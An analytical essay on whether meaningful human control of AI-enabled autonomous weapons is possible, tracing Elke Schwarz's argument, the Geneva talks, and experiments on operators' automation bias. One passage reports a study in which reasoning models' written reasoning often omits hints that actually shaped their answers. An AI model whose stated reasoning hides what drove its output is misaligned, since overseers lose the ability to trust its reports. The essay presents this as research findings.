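# Elke Schwarz on whether meaningful human control of autonomous weapons is possible

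## What did "meaningful human control" mean in the Geneva talks of 2018?

On 29 August 2018 the political theorist Elke Schwarz published *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* on Humanitarian Law & Policy, a blog that the International Committee of the Red Cross hosts without endorsing its posts. Schwarz works at Queen Mary University of London and is a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who want limits on military robots. A United Nations group on autonomous weapons was holding its third meeting in Geneva that week, and "meaningful human control" was likely to be a central theme. Schwarz doubted that people could keep morally meaningful control over weapons that run on artificial intelligence. She did not claim to have proved it impossible, and she accepted that the phrase could be useful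 in drafting law.

### The weapons and the forum

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without human action once someone has activated it. By 2018, states had not agreed on a more exact definition. In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the ICRC based a broad definition on two "critical functions", which are selecting a target (searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. A drone that navigates by itself but needs a pilot to choose the target and fire has no autonomy in its critical functions.

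Armies already own weapons that fit this definition. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes an anti-tank artillery system that one delegation presented. The crew chooses a target area and fires. The warhead carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan a circle 200 metres across. Each munition attacks a target if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call it back after release. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, and the presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive shell. Whether the crew has meaningful control depends on what the phrase means, which the delegates did not agree on.

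The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. According to the United Nations (2017), its parties decided in December 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. The group first met in November 2017 and works by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. One delegation can strike out a sentence or stop a treaty negotiation from starting. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the main campaign for a ban, complained to VOA after the August session that "even a single one can hold back the desires of the majority".

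International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. Three of its rules came up constantly in the talks. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). None of these rules mentions human control, and the dispute in Geneva was largely about whether they imply it and, if so, how much.

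### From a British policy paper to the GGE

The phrase came from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In April 2013 the group published *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But under Ministry of Defence doctrine, it was only a "small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and the second could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some parameters for a mission. If that is enough for "human control", the minister's promise excludes almost nothing. The group therefore added the word "meaningful".

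Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over *individual attacks* and set out minimum requirements for it. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and the reasons for proposing any particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

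The phrase then spread without the words that specified what humans should control. Many states welcomed it at a CCW expert meeting in May 2014. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that people were already using it variously to mean control over weapon systems, critical functions, or individual attacks. These meanings could lead to different rulings on the anti-tank system. Its sensors perform both critical functions, so a rule that required human control over those functions would probably forbid it. A rule about individual attacks might allow it, provided that firing into a known area counts as one attack and the crew understood what was there.

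### What control asks of a commander

By 2016 there were fuller lists of what control involves. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote one for CCW delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, as part of a project with Article 36. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not have substantive control. The ICRC put a similar list before the same meeting, and Schwarz took the elements she discusses from these two organisations.

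*Predictable and reliable technology.* A predictable weapon does what its users expect within known limits, and a reliable one does so consistently. Roff and Moyes added that it should fail gracefully. In both lists, predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine. A missile-defence gun that stays in one place, has a single task and fires at incoming rockets for a short time is fairly predictable. The ICRC thought a weapon could lose this predictability once it moves over a wide area, takes on several tasks or learns as it operates. A commander therefore needs to know how the weapon will behave in the place where it will be used. For the anti-tank munition, that means knowing what its sensors will identify as a tank and what else in the circle might look like one.

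Roff and Moyes wanted systems to be transparent enough for operators to question them about their goals and the reasoning behind their actions, through an interface built for a practical user rather than "an ideal user in a lab". The ICRC doesn't list transparency separately, but it does call for knowledge of how the weapon functions.

The user needs accurate information to understand the outcome they want, the technology and the context in which it will work. A commander then weighs what they expect the weapon to do against the risk of unwanted results. The larger the area and the longer the weapon operates, the less information the commander has for this judgment.

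The requirement for timely intervention is weaker than it sounds. Roff and Moyes required a person to start the process while the information behind the decision was still relevant. After that, they asked only for a means of intervention by "another system, process, or human", and they allowed that "timely" might mean picoseconds. An automatic cut-out could meet this later requirement. The ICRC counted human intervention during development, deployment and use, and then asked whether control in the first two stages can make up for little or none while the weapon is choosing and attacking its target.

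*Accountability* means that identifiable people must answer for what happens and know beforehand that they will. Roff and Moyes extended this to the organisations that produce the systems.

Roff and Moyes also applied these requirements to each individual attack. Approving a campaign does not give a general control of the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. But they admitted that the law does not settle how large an area, or how long a period, a single attack may cover. If one "attack" can last all day and range across a province, one order can authorise many killings that nobody has looked at separately. They wanted the control requirement to stop the meaning of "attack" from being stretched in this way.

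### Who wanted what in 2018

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked for the strictest version, with human control over both critical functions for each individual attack and a ban on weapons that operate without it. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the GGE start negotiating a binding treaty to ensure "meaningful human control over critical functions". Regina Surber of the ICT4Peace Foundation reported on the August session in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (2018). She listed 26 participants that insisted on a treaty, including China, which did so only for "fully" autonomous weapons. France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration of principles, and Surber grouped Switzerland with them.

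Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed both a treaty and a declaration. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, they called concrete action "premature" and wanted the talks to explore the benefits of autonomous weapons. Britain did not join them but, according to UNA-UK, maintained that existing international law was sufficient.

The United States gave its reasons in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper dated 28 August, the day before Schwarz's post. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the American delegation preferred this wording to any version of "human control". The word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible. For example, the Phalanx gun, which defends ships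 against incoming missiles, reacts faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be more appropriate.

The American case for "judgment" relies on the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves each recommended strike by reflex, and so exercises hardly any judgment. Automation can support judgment by taking over routine tasks and leaving the operator time to understand the situation. The delegation added that IHL treaties have never treated control as an end in itself, and that a guided missile may carry out a commander's intention better than an unguided one.

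The case of an operator who presses a button by reflex is a good objection to a crude notion of control. Roff and Moyes had used nearly the same point as their second premise and concluded that control must include understanding, while the United States concluded that control was the wrong thing to ask for. The American directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces they can readily understand, but it sets no minimum. If the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the theatre and the function within a weapon, it is hard to say which weapon would fail the standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that the United States still rejected the term "human control" in March 2026.

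### Why the vagueness helped

In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force. States used different words for this, and the chair, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, collected the variants in a menu that appears in the group's report. It contains four verbs such as "maintaining" and "ensuring", six qualifiers from "meaningful" to "minimum indispensable extent of", and eight nouns including "control", "judgment" and "supervision", which can be combined into 192 phrases.

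Agreement of this kind is easy to reach, but it is still useful. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two Italian scholars, credited the phrase with "constructive ambiguity" in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019). It is easy to understand, and it lets delegates discuss what people must do without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also called the requirement "little more than an empty box". A supporter of a ban can take meaningful control to mean a person with a hand on the trigger, while others, as a critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed, can take it to include an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years before the attack.

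UNIDIR did not think the lack of a definition was fatal, since IHL already uses other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof also saw benefits in imprecision, but argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that no interpretation of the phrase should weaken the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. This minimum would not establish how much control a person needs beyond what those rules already require.

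The term's vagueness kept all sides in the talks, but it also gave opponents of a treaty a reason to delay. According to Surber, several of them said that states had to understand what human control was, and where in the targeting process it belonged, before they could regulate it.

### What the August session produced

The session ended early on 1 September, eight hours late. The delegates agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", none of which contains the words "meaningful human control". Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and should not talk about the technology as if it were human.

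The group asked for ten more days of discussion in 2019 under the same mandate. It also did not recommend a new treaty or a declaration. When the parties to the existing treaty met in November 2018, Russia alone got the ten days cut to seven, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018).

### Accountability and moral decision

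States came closest to agreement on responsibility, and the law can hold people responsible even if they knew very little. The ICRC thought a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon with unpredictable effects might be criminally liable for any resulting violations if the decision was reckless, but it warned that knowledge or intent could be hard to establish. The United States held that commanders remain responsible whether or not they have manual control. On either view, a court may be able to hold someone accountable for an attack even if nobody considered its particular victims.

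To make a moral decision, a person must also weigh the particular attack, with some grasp of whom it will kill and why, and be able to decide against it. Article 36 believed that the law itself depends on this. No formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive, so whoever applies the rule of proportionality must make a moral judgment. Article 36 has therefore described meaningful human control as legal decision-making together with "deliberative moral reasoning" for each attack. The GGE's principles reduced the moral part to a remark that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide further work.

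Schwarz allowed that a shared definition of meaningful human control might help settle legal accountability, but it could still leave an operator without the attention, knowledge or time needed for the decision to kill to be their own.

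## Why does Schwarz doubt that people can control AI weapons in a morally meaningful way?

Schwarz began her ICRC post by rejecting instrumentalism, the view that technologies are neutral tools and that their users fully direct what those tools do. Her example was the telephone. A landline seems to fit this view because it does little besides let people talk to someone in another place. A smartphone also makes calls, but it has changed what its owners pay attention to and what others expect of them, although hardly anyone bought one for that purpose. Schwarz concluded that technology shapes its users' aims and how they make decisions.

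If Schwarz is right, putting a person in charge of a weapon does not guarantee human judgment, because working with the weapon may change how that person judges. The telephone example shows only that such influence is possible, since smartphone owners still decide whom to call. Schwarz therefore had to show that AI weapons affect the decision to kill in particular, and she gave three reasons to think they do.

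### How operators think

Schwarz took her account of human reasoning from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). His briefing for the GGE's April session, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018), distinguished deliberative from automatic reasoning. Deliberative reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Automatic reasoning comes first, but people can override it when a situation is new or demands their attention.

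People who reason automatically are bad at judging targets because they settle on an answer without looking for alternatives and build a story from whatever evidence is at hand. Sharkey imagined an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles. In another of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. If a computer has already labelled the man a target, the operator is even less likely to look around because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and neglect contrary information. Schwarz held that this bias also affects people whose job is to review the machine's decisions.

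Sharkey classified weapons by how much they leave to a person:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
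| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejected level 3 even though a person approves every attack at that level, which many people would call human control. But he did think that people could control weapons. He ended with a list of conditions, including full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly.

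Schwarz drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same psychology. She conceded that training and experience with a particular system might overcome the tendency to reason automatically. But she feared that an operator might be unable to form a "mental model" of an AI system, a working idea of what it does and how it could fail. Without one, the operator cannot tell when to stop trusting the system.

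### What operators can know

An AI system works on data, so someone has to turn the battlefield into labelled categories before the system can assess anything, and whatever does not fit into data is left out. In her ICRC post, Schwarz accepted that labelling works well for fixed categories such as chairs and cats, but thought it worked less well for friendship, enmity or culture. This is a serious problem for a weapon, since whether someone is an enemy often depends on such relations. Software might correctly detect the man and the rifle in Sharkey's example but have no category for protecting goats.

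Neural networks may also reach their results through calculations that their engineers cannot follow. Schwarz thought that to keep control of a moral decision, people must clearly understand the system's data, where the data came from and the logic of the algorithms. This is a demanding standard. Soldiers act on radar and reports from other units without being able to reconstruct how either was produced.

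Schwarz's longer 2021 article, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, supports a more modest version of this argument. It describes a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. The network sorted the pictures by their backgrounds, snow for wolves and grass for dogs. Its answers would look right until someone showed it a dog in the snow, and an operator who saw only the word "wolf" could not foresee the mistake. To avoid it, the operator would need to know which features the system relied on, but would not need to follow the calculation.

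The article also compares a machine's recommendation with an order from a human commander. An operator usually knows something of the commander's background and biases, which gives them some basis for questioning an order. Someone who had worked with a targeting system for months might similarly learn its typical errors, so the comparison again depends on whether operators can build a mental model of the system.

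### How much time they have

Speed is the main attraction of autonomous weapons. Schwarz pointed to the Phalanx gun, which responds within seconds, and expected AI to leave people even less time to intervene.

Schwarz also argued that systems that predict and recommend present their results as actions to take, which creates a sense of urgency even if the operator could safely wait. She suggested that this might affect how people interpret "necessity" and "imminence" when they justify lethal force. A slower system would not remove this pressure, because it comes from the form of the output.

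### From three limits to a doubt

The argument of the 2018 post can take this form:

1. A person makes a morally meaningful decision to use a weapon only if they understand how it is likely to behave, can intervene in time and are able to challenge its output.
2. AI makes weapons harder to understand, leaves less time to intervene and makes operators less likely to challenge the output.
3. It is therefore doubtful that people can keep morally meaningful control of AI weapons.

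The conclusion needs a further premise about how much understanding, time and independence is enough, because AI may reduce all three and still leave enough. Schwarz did not say where the minimum lies. Much of her wording in the ICRC post is about degree, with moral agency "diminished" and the space for it closing "progressively". This wording supports her "I am doubtful", but it is also compatible with adequate control in some settings, such as a system with a single task in a place its crew knows well.

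Schwarz's later wording is stronger. In 2021 she wrote that the conditions for moral agency "cannot be ensured" with autonomous weapons, which could be true even if operators often did exercise moral agency. In April 2023 she told a House of Lords committee, in *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, that the three limits "eradicate" people's ability to make appropriate moral decisions with these weapons. She restated the limits there but gave no new argument for moving from "diminished" to "eradicate". In the same submission, she made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that nobody can at present responsibly use autonomous weapons on highly dynamic battlefields or against people.

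The conclusion can also be made true by definition. In a statement that Sharkey delivered in April, ICRAC (2018) remarked that a weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous. If an autonomous weapon selects its own targets and control means that a human decides on each target, the two are incompatible regardless of human psychology. Schwarz's argument is more interesting because it also applies to weapons with a person who approves or triggers each attack.

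### The operator as a component

Her 2021 article is mainly about weapons of this kind. One example is ATLAS, a US Army targeting aid for ground vehicles. Its software lists "objects of interest" and the crew chooses among them. The Army insists that the machine cannot pull the trigger. This resembles Sharkey's level 2, which he might accept if the crew had enough time. But the programme aimed to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand.

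Schwarz argued that an AI weapon is a network of sensors, software, data links and people, and that the operator is one of its components, not a controller standing outside it. She borrowed the term "cognitive assemblage" for this network from the theorist Katherine Hayles. By the time a target appears on the screen, the software has selected what to show and the interface has narrowed what the operator can do about it.

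The article also sets out what moral agency requires, which the 2018 post left mostly implicit. Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who base moral responsibility on "guidance control". On her reading, people must understand themselves as moral agents in a society with values and expectations, know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and decide by a process that is their own, without duress or undue influence. Automation bias therefore matters even when an operator has a veto, because someone who approves a strike because the computer recommended it may not be acting on their own judgment.

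However, the theory gives less support to her point about speed. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish guidance control from the power to do otherwise, and hold that a person can be responsible without that power. A commander who knowingly launches a weapon and cannot recall it may still be responsible for what it does, just as a soldier is responsible for firing a bullet. The commander's responsibility depends on whether the decision to launch was informed and the commander's own. If Schwarz relies on this theory, her case rests mainly on ignorance and undue influence, and a lack of time matters only to the extent that it causes them.

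Schwarz also worried that if software takes over the difficult parts of targeting, soldiers may eventually lose the moral skill they would need to overrule it. She presented this as a risk and did not measure it.

### Could training help?

Her concession about training matters because a weakness that training can cure is not a fixed limit of the human mind. Schwarz answers that people learn slowly and AI systems change often. The phrase about a mental model comes from a 2003 NATO paper by Richard Breton and Éloi Bossé, who studied automation in general. In their account, operators can step in only if they recognise something in the display that matches a model in their long-term memory. After a software update, that model may be wrong. In her second post for the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, Schwarz (2024) cited a suggestion that drone systems need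 updates every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, and thought AI systems would probably need them more often.

This is a good reply, but how good depends on what the updates change. Retraining the software might change which objects it labels as tanks, while repairing a radio link does not. An army could also keep a tested version in service for longer and retrain its crews before each major change, but it would then lose some effectiveness against an enemy that adapts. So armies have to choose between effectiveness and control, and Schwarz is pessimistic partly because she expects them to choose effectiveness.

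In the 2024 post, Schwarz gave reasons for that prediction. Testing takes time, which is scarce in war. Venture capitalists had put some $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021, and she argued that they want the defence sector to adopt Silicon Valley's habit of taking risks and fixing failures later. She also rejected instrumentalism again, arguing that once a system is everywhere, people stop asking whether to use it and start asking how to use it more widely. For example, an army might buy software to recognise known targets and then use it to "discover" new suspects. By then she was also concerned about decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a person who formally decides. She wanted more attention to when armies should not use AI at all.

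### Which soldier is the comparison?

Soldiers without AI also kill through panic, anger and error. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that humans are the main obstacle to compliance with international humanitarian law, and that removing human control is likely to reduce unnecessary deaths. He lists confirmation bias and overconfidence among human failings. If Schwarz compares a hurried operator using AI with a calm, reflective soldier, AI will look worse than it should.

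She took up this problem with Neil Renic, a scholar of the ethics of war, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023). They accept that soldiers often commit atrocities in a rage, and note that human misidentification led to nearly half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. But some of the worst killing in history was cold and organised. In Vietnam, American commanders used the body count as a measure of success, which encouraged soldiers to treat almost anyone as an enemy.

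Renic and Schwarz use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work to explain how people come to take part in such killing. In his account, superiors authorise the violence, routine breaks it into tasks that leave few occasions for doubt, and the killers stop regarding their victims as human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to have similar effects. Operators defer to a computer whose judgement seems better than their own, concentrate on procedure, and treat the target as a pattern in data. Renic and Schwarz do not equate this with genocide, and they acknowledge that the problem is older than AI.

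Their history shows that armies can commit atrocities without anger, but not whether angry soldiers or autonomous weapons would kill more civilians in a given war, which is the question Heller raised. Schwarz and Renic replied to him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They denied that critics assume soldiers are good, and accused Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imagined machine. Some of his evidence for machine accuracy came from companies, including a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic looked instead at AI targeting in use, citing a report that a person using the American Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

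They have another objection that does not depend on error rates. Soldiers often fail to show restraint but are capable of it, whereas a machine has no conception of the value of a life. Faster chips or better data would not change that. But the 2018 argument was about operators, who have moral understanding and may lack the opportunity to use it. Someone could agree that machines have no such understanding and still think that a well-designed system would give operators enough time and information to use theirs.

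### "Autonomous control is human control"

The ICRC's blog also published the opposite view. Tim McFarland, who trained in mechanical engineering and law, argued in *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) that an autonomous weapon is a means by which people exercise control. Its computer runs software that people wrote, and unless it malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. A commander who chooses an autonomous weapon over an ordinary one is therefore choosing a decision process that people specified earlier over a decision that someone makes during the attack, rather than handing a decision to a machine.

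For McFarland, meaningful control consists of whatever human or technical measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. These measures may or may not include a person supervising the weapon. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland also says that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations under IHL. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* similarly places control earlier in a weapon's life, with its designers and the planners who authorise its use.

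A reader of McFarland's ICRC post objected that programmers could hardly control what a weapon learned after they had finished programming it. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify in advance that the results were acceptable. But he left open whether they would need to foresee every change in its behaviour or only keep it within limits, and whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review.

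Renic and Schwarz call this kind of argument, which they find in Heller and the ethicist Deane Baker, "true but incomplete". People do build these weapons and decide to use them. But developers train an AI system as well as programming it, so they can specify the result they want without knowing how the system will reach it. The programmer has never heard of the person the weapon eventually kills, and the operator may not know why the software picked that person. Both have contributed to the death, perhaps without making a moral decision about it.

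McFarland partly agrees. He writes that operators might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the choice of individual targets to software. He still regards this as human control, and suggests that people who want human involvement for other reasons, such as dignity, should argue for it separately. For Schwarz, a policy about a class of targets cannot replace a moral decision to kill a particular person in that class.

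Ordinary warfare creates a difficulty for Schwarz's argument. Heller gives the example of "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing whom they might hit. Schwarz and Renic reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a human being, while an autonomous weapon does not. But the soldier should be compared with the commander who launches the weapon, who also understands this. A better reason for treating the cases differently is that the soldier may be able to foresee more. Someone who fires into a small wood knows roughly where the bullets will go, while a commander who sends an AI weapon over a city for a day may have little idea whom it will attack. The commander could reduce that difference by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates.

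## Does the evidence on operators, data and speed support her?

Evidence since 2018 supports a narrower version of Schwarz's claim about operators. People tend to follow a computer's bad advice when they can't check the answer another way, and often ignore its advice when they can. The evidence on opaque systems and on speed is also mixed, partly because some familiar examples don't support the points people use them to make.

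### When do operators defer to a computer?

Schwarz drew on well-established research. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, wrote about military decision aids in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She advised against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable and people who only monitor one become complacent. In 2006 she added that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", letting operators feel less responsible for their actions. But much of the early evidence came from aviation, and few researchers had tested people on military targeting.

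Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these rates include people who corrected a mistake, so they do not measure bias alone.

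Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good changes of answer from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, against 18% for the public. But the cadets were no better at taking correct advice, which they rejected in 44% of all the trials analysed, against 45% for the public. Some people who rejected it may have been confident in their first answer, which the experiment could not distinguish from distrust of the AI.

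Cadets learn about AI and its responsible use at West Point, and Kahn and colleagues think this training helped, although they could not prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in untimed practice, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in training, which suggests sound judgment.

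Participants deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then 423 online. Participants saw eight images in turn, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall what the mark was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy was 72% and 65% before the advice, but fell to 54% and 41% in the cases where the robot disagreed. They deferred this often even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

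The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting. They made the task hard to check, since the mark had vanished and participants could compare the robot's opinion only with their own uncertain memory. Those who felt surer of their first answer were more likely to keep it.

An Australian experiment made checking easy and got the opposite result. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 officer cadets, who had to decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some films carried labels like those object-recognition software produces. The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. The cadets could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had warned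 them that labels might be mistaken. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The largest of these experiments on military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

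This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But a soldier can trust software less than a colleague and still approve its mistakes. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them.

Schwarz's claim that people tend to trust computers uncritically is therefore too general. The risk seems greatest when the operator has little evidence apart from the recommendation. A gunner watching a live camera may be able to see that a label is wrong. An analyst who gets a name that software has drawn from thousands of intercepted messages is more like Holbrook's participants, unless the analyst also gets the underlying intelligence and time to read it.

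### What can people find out about the system?

The wolf-and-dog network in Schwarz's 2021 article was designed to fail. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built it for their 2016 paper *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.

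Ten of the 27 students trusted the network at this point. The researchers then showed them which parts of each picture had most influenced the result, and the number who trusted it fell to three. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

The first result partly supports Schwarz, since over a third of a technically trained group accepted a bad system after seeing it fail. But a simple display changed most of their minds without requiring them to follow the network's calculations. The fault was unusually easy to see, however. If a targeting system relied on a subtle combination of movements and telephone contacts, an analyst who saw them highlighted might still not know whether they were good reasons to suspect someone.

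Neural networks can learn to rely on incidental features of their training images. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could also identify the hospital an image came from almost perfectly, which helped them estimate how likely pneumonia was. Writers on AI often illustrate this fault with a story about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. That story is probably a legend. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen traced many versions of it, which differ in their details, and found no original report.

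Schwarz's example in her ICRC post was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. She wrote that it took years to get to the heart of what had caused it, which is fair for the whole dispute but not for the first official account. American regulators published a joint explanation on 30 September, less than five months after the crash. They traced it to a large automated sale by a mutual fund company, to which other traders and their algorithms reacted. The argument about causes continued, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulation that had contributed to the crash.

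The crash is also poor evidence about neural networks, because the fund's selling program followed a simple rule that people had written and could read. Nobody foresaw how such programs would behave together in large numbers. Armies whose systems react to one another could face the same problem, even if engineers fully understand each system separately.

Some newer AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but an operator could read that reasoning carefully and still not learn why the system had chosen a target. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints into questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was 39%. These results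 also complicate the Israeli result, because a detailed explanation that makes soldiers more willing to use software is only helpful if it is accurate.

### Where is the decision when a weapon acts in seconds?

The Phalanx gun has its own radars and computer. One radar searches for approaching objects, and the computer works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. A second radar tracks both the target and the stream of bullets while the gun fires, so that the computer can correct the aim. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second, so at the gun's short range a sailor has a few seconds to react.

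The important human decision therefore comes earlier, when the crew puts the gun into automatic mode. They can instead choose a mode in which a person must approve firing, or make the gun hold fire. Schwarz is right that nobody can deliberate about each missile in automatic mode. But the crew can know a good deal about the surrounding sea and air before they switch to that mode, and the usual target is a missile with nobody aboard, so Phalanx is weak evidence that people cannot make a moral decision to kill.

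The record of the Patriot air-defence system is better evidence for her view. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns to a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated system misidentified the aircraft, and the established practice was to favour its automatic settings.

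In the Tornado case, the computer classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. A person made the final decision, but the training encouraged the deference to the computer that Schwarz hoped training might overcome.

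Distrust of computers can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. More time might have helped both this crew and the Patriot crew, but teaching crews in general to trust computers less would have helped only the Patriot crew.

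### Who sets the pace in Gaza?

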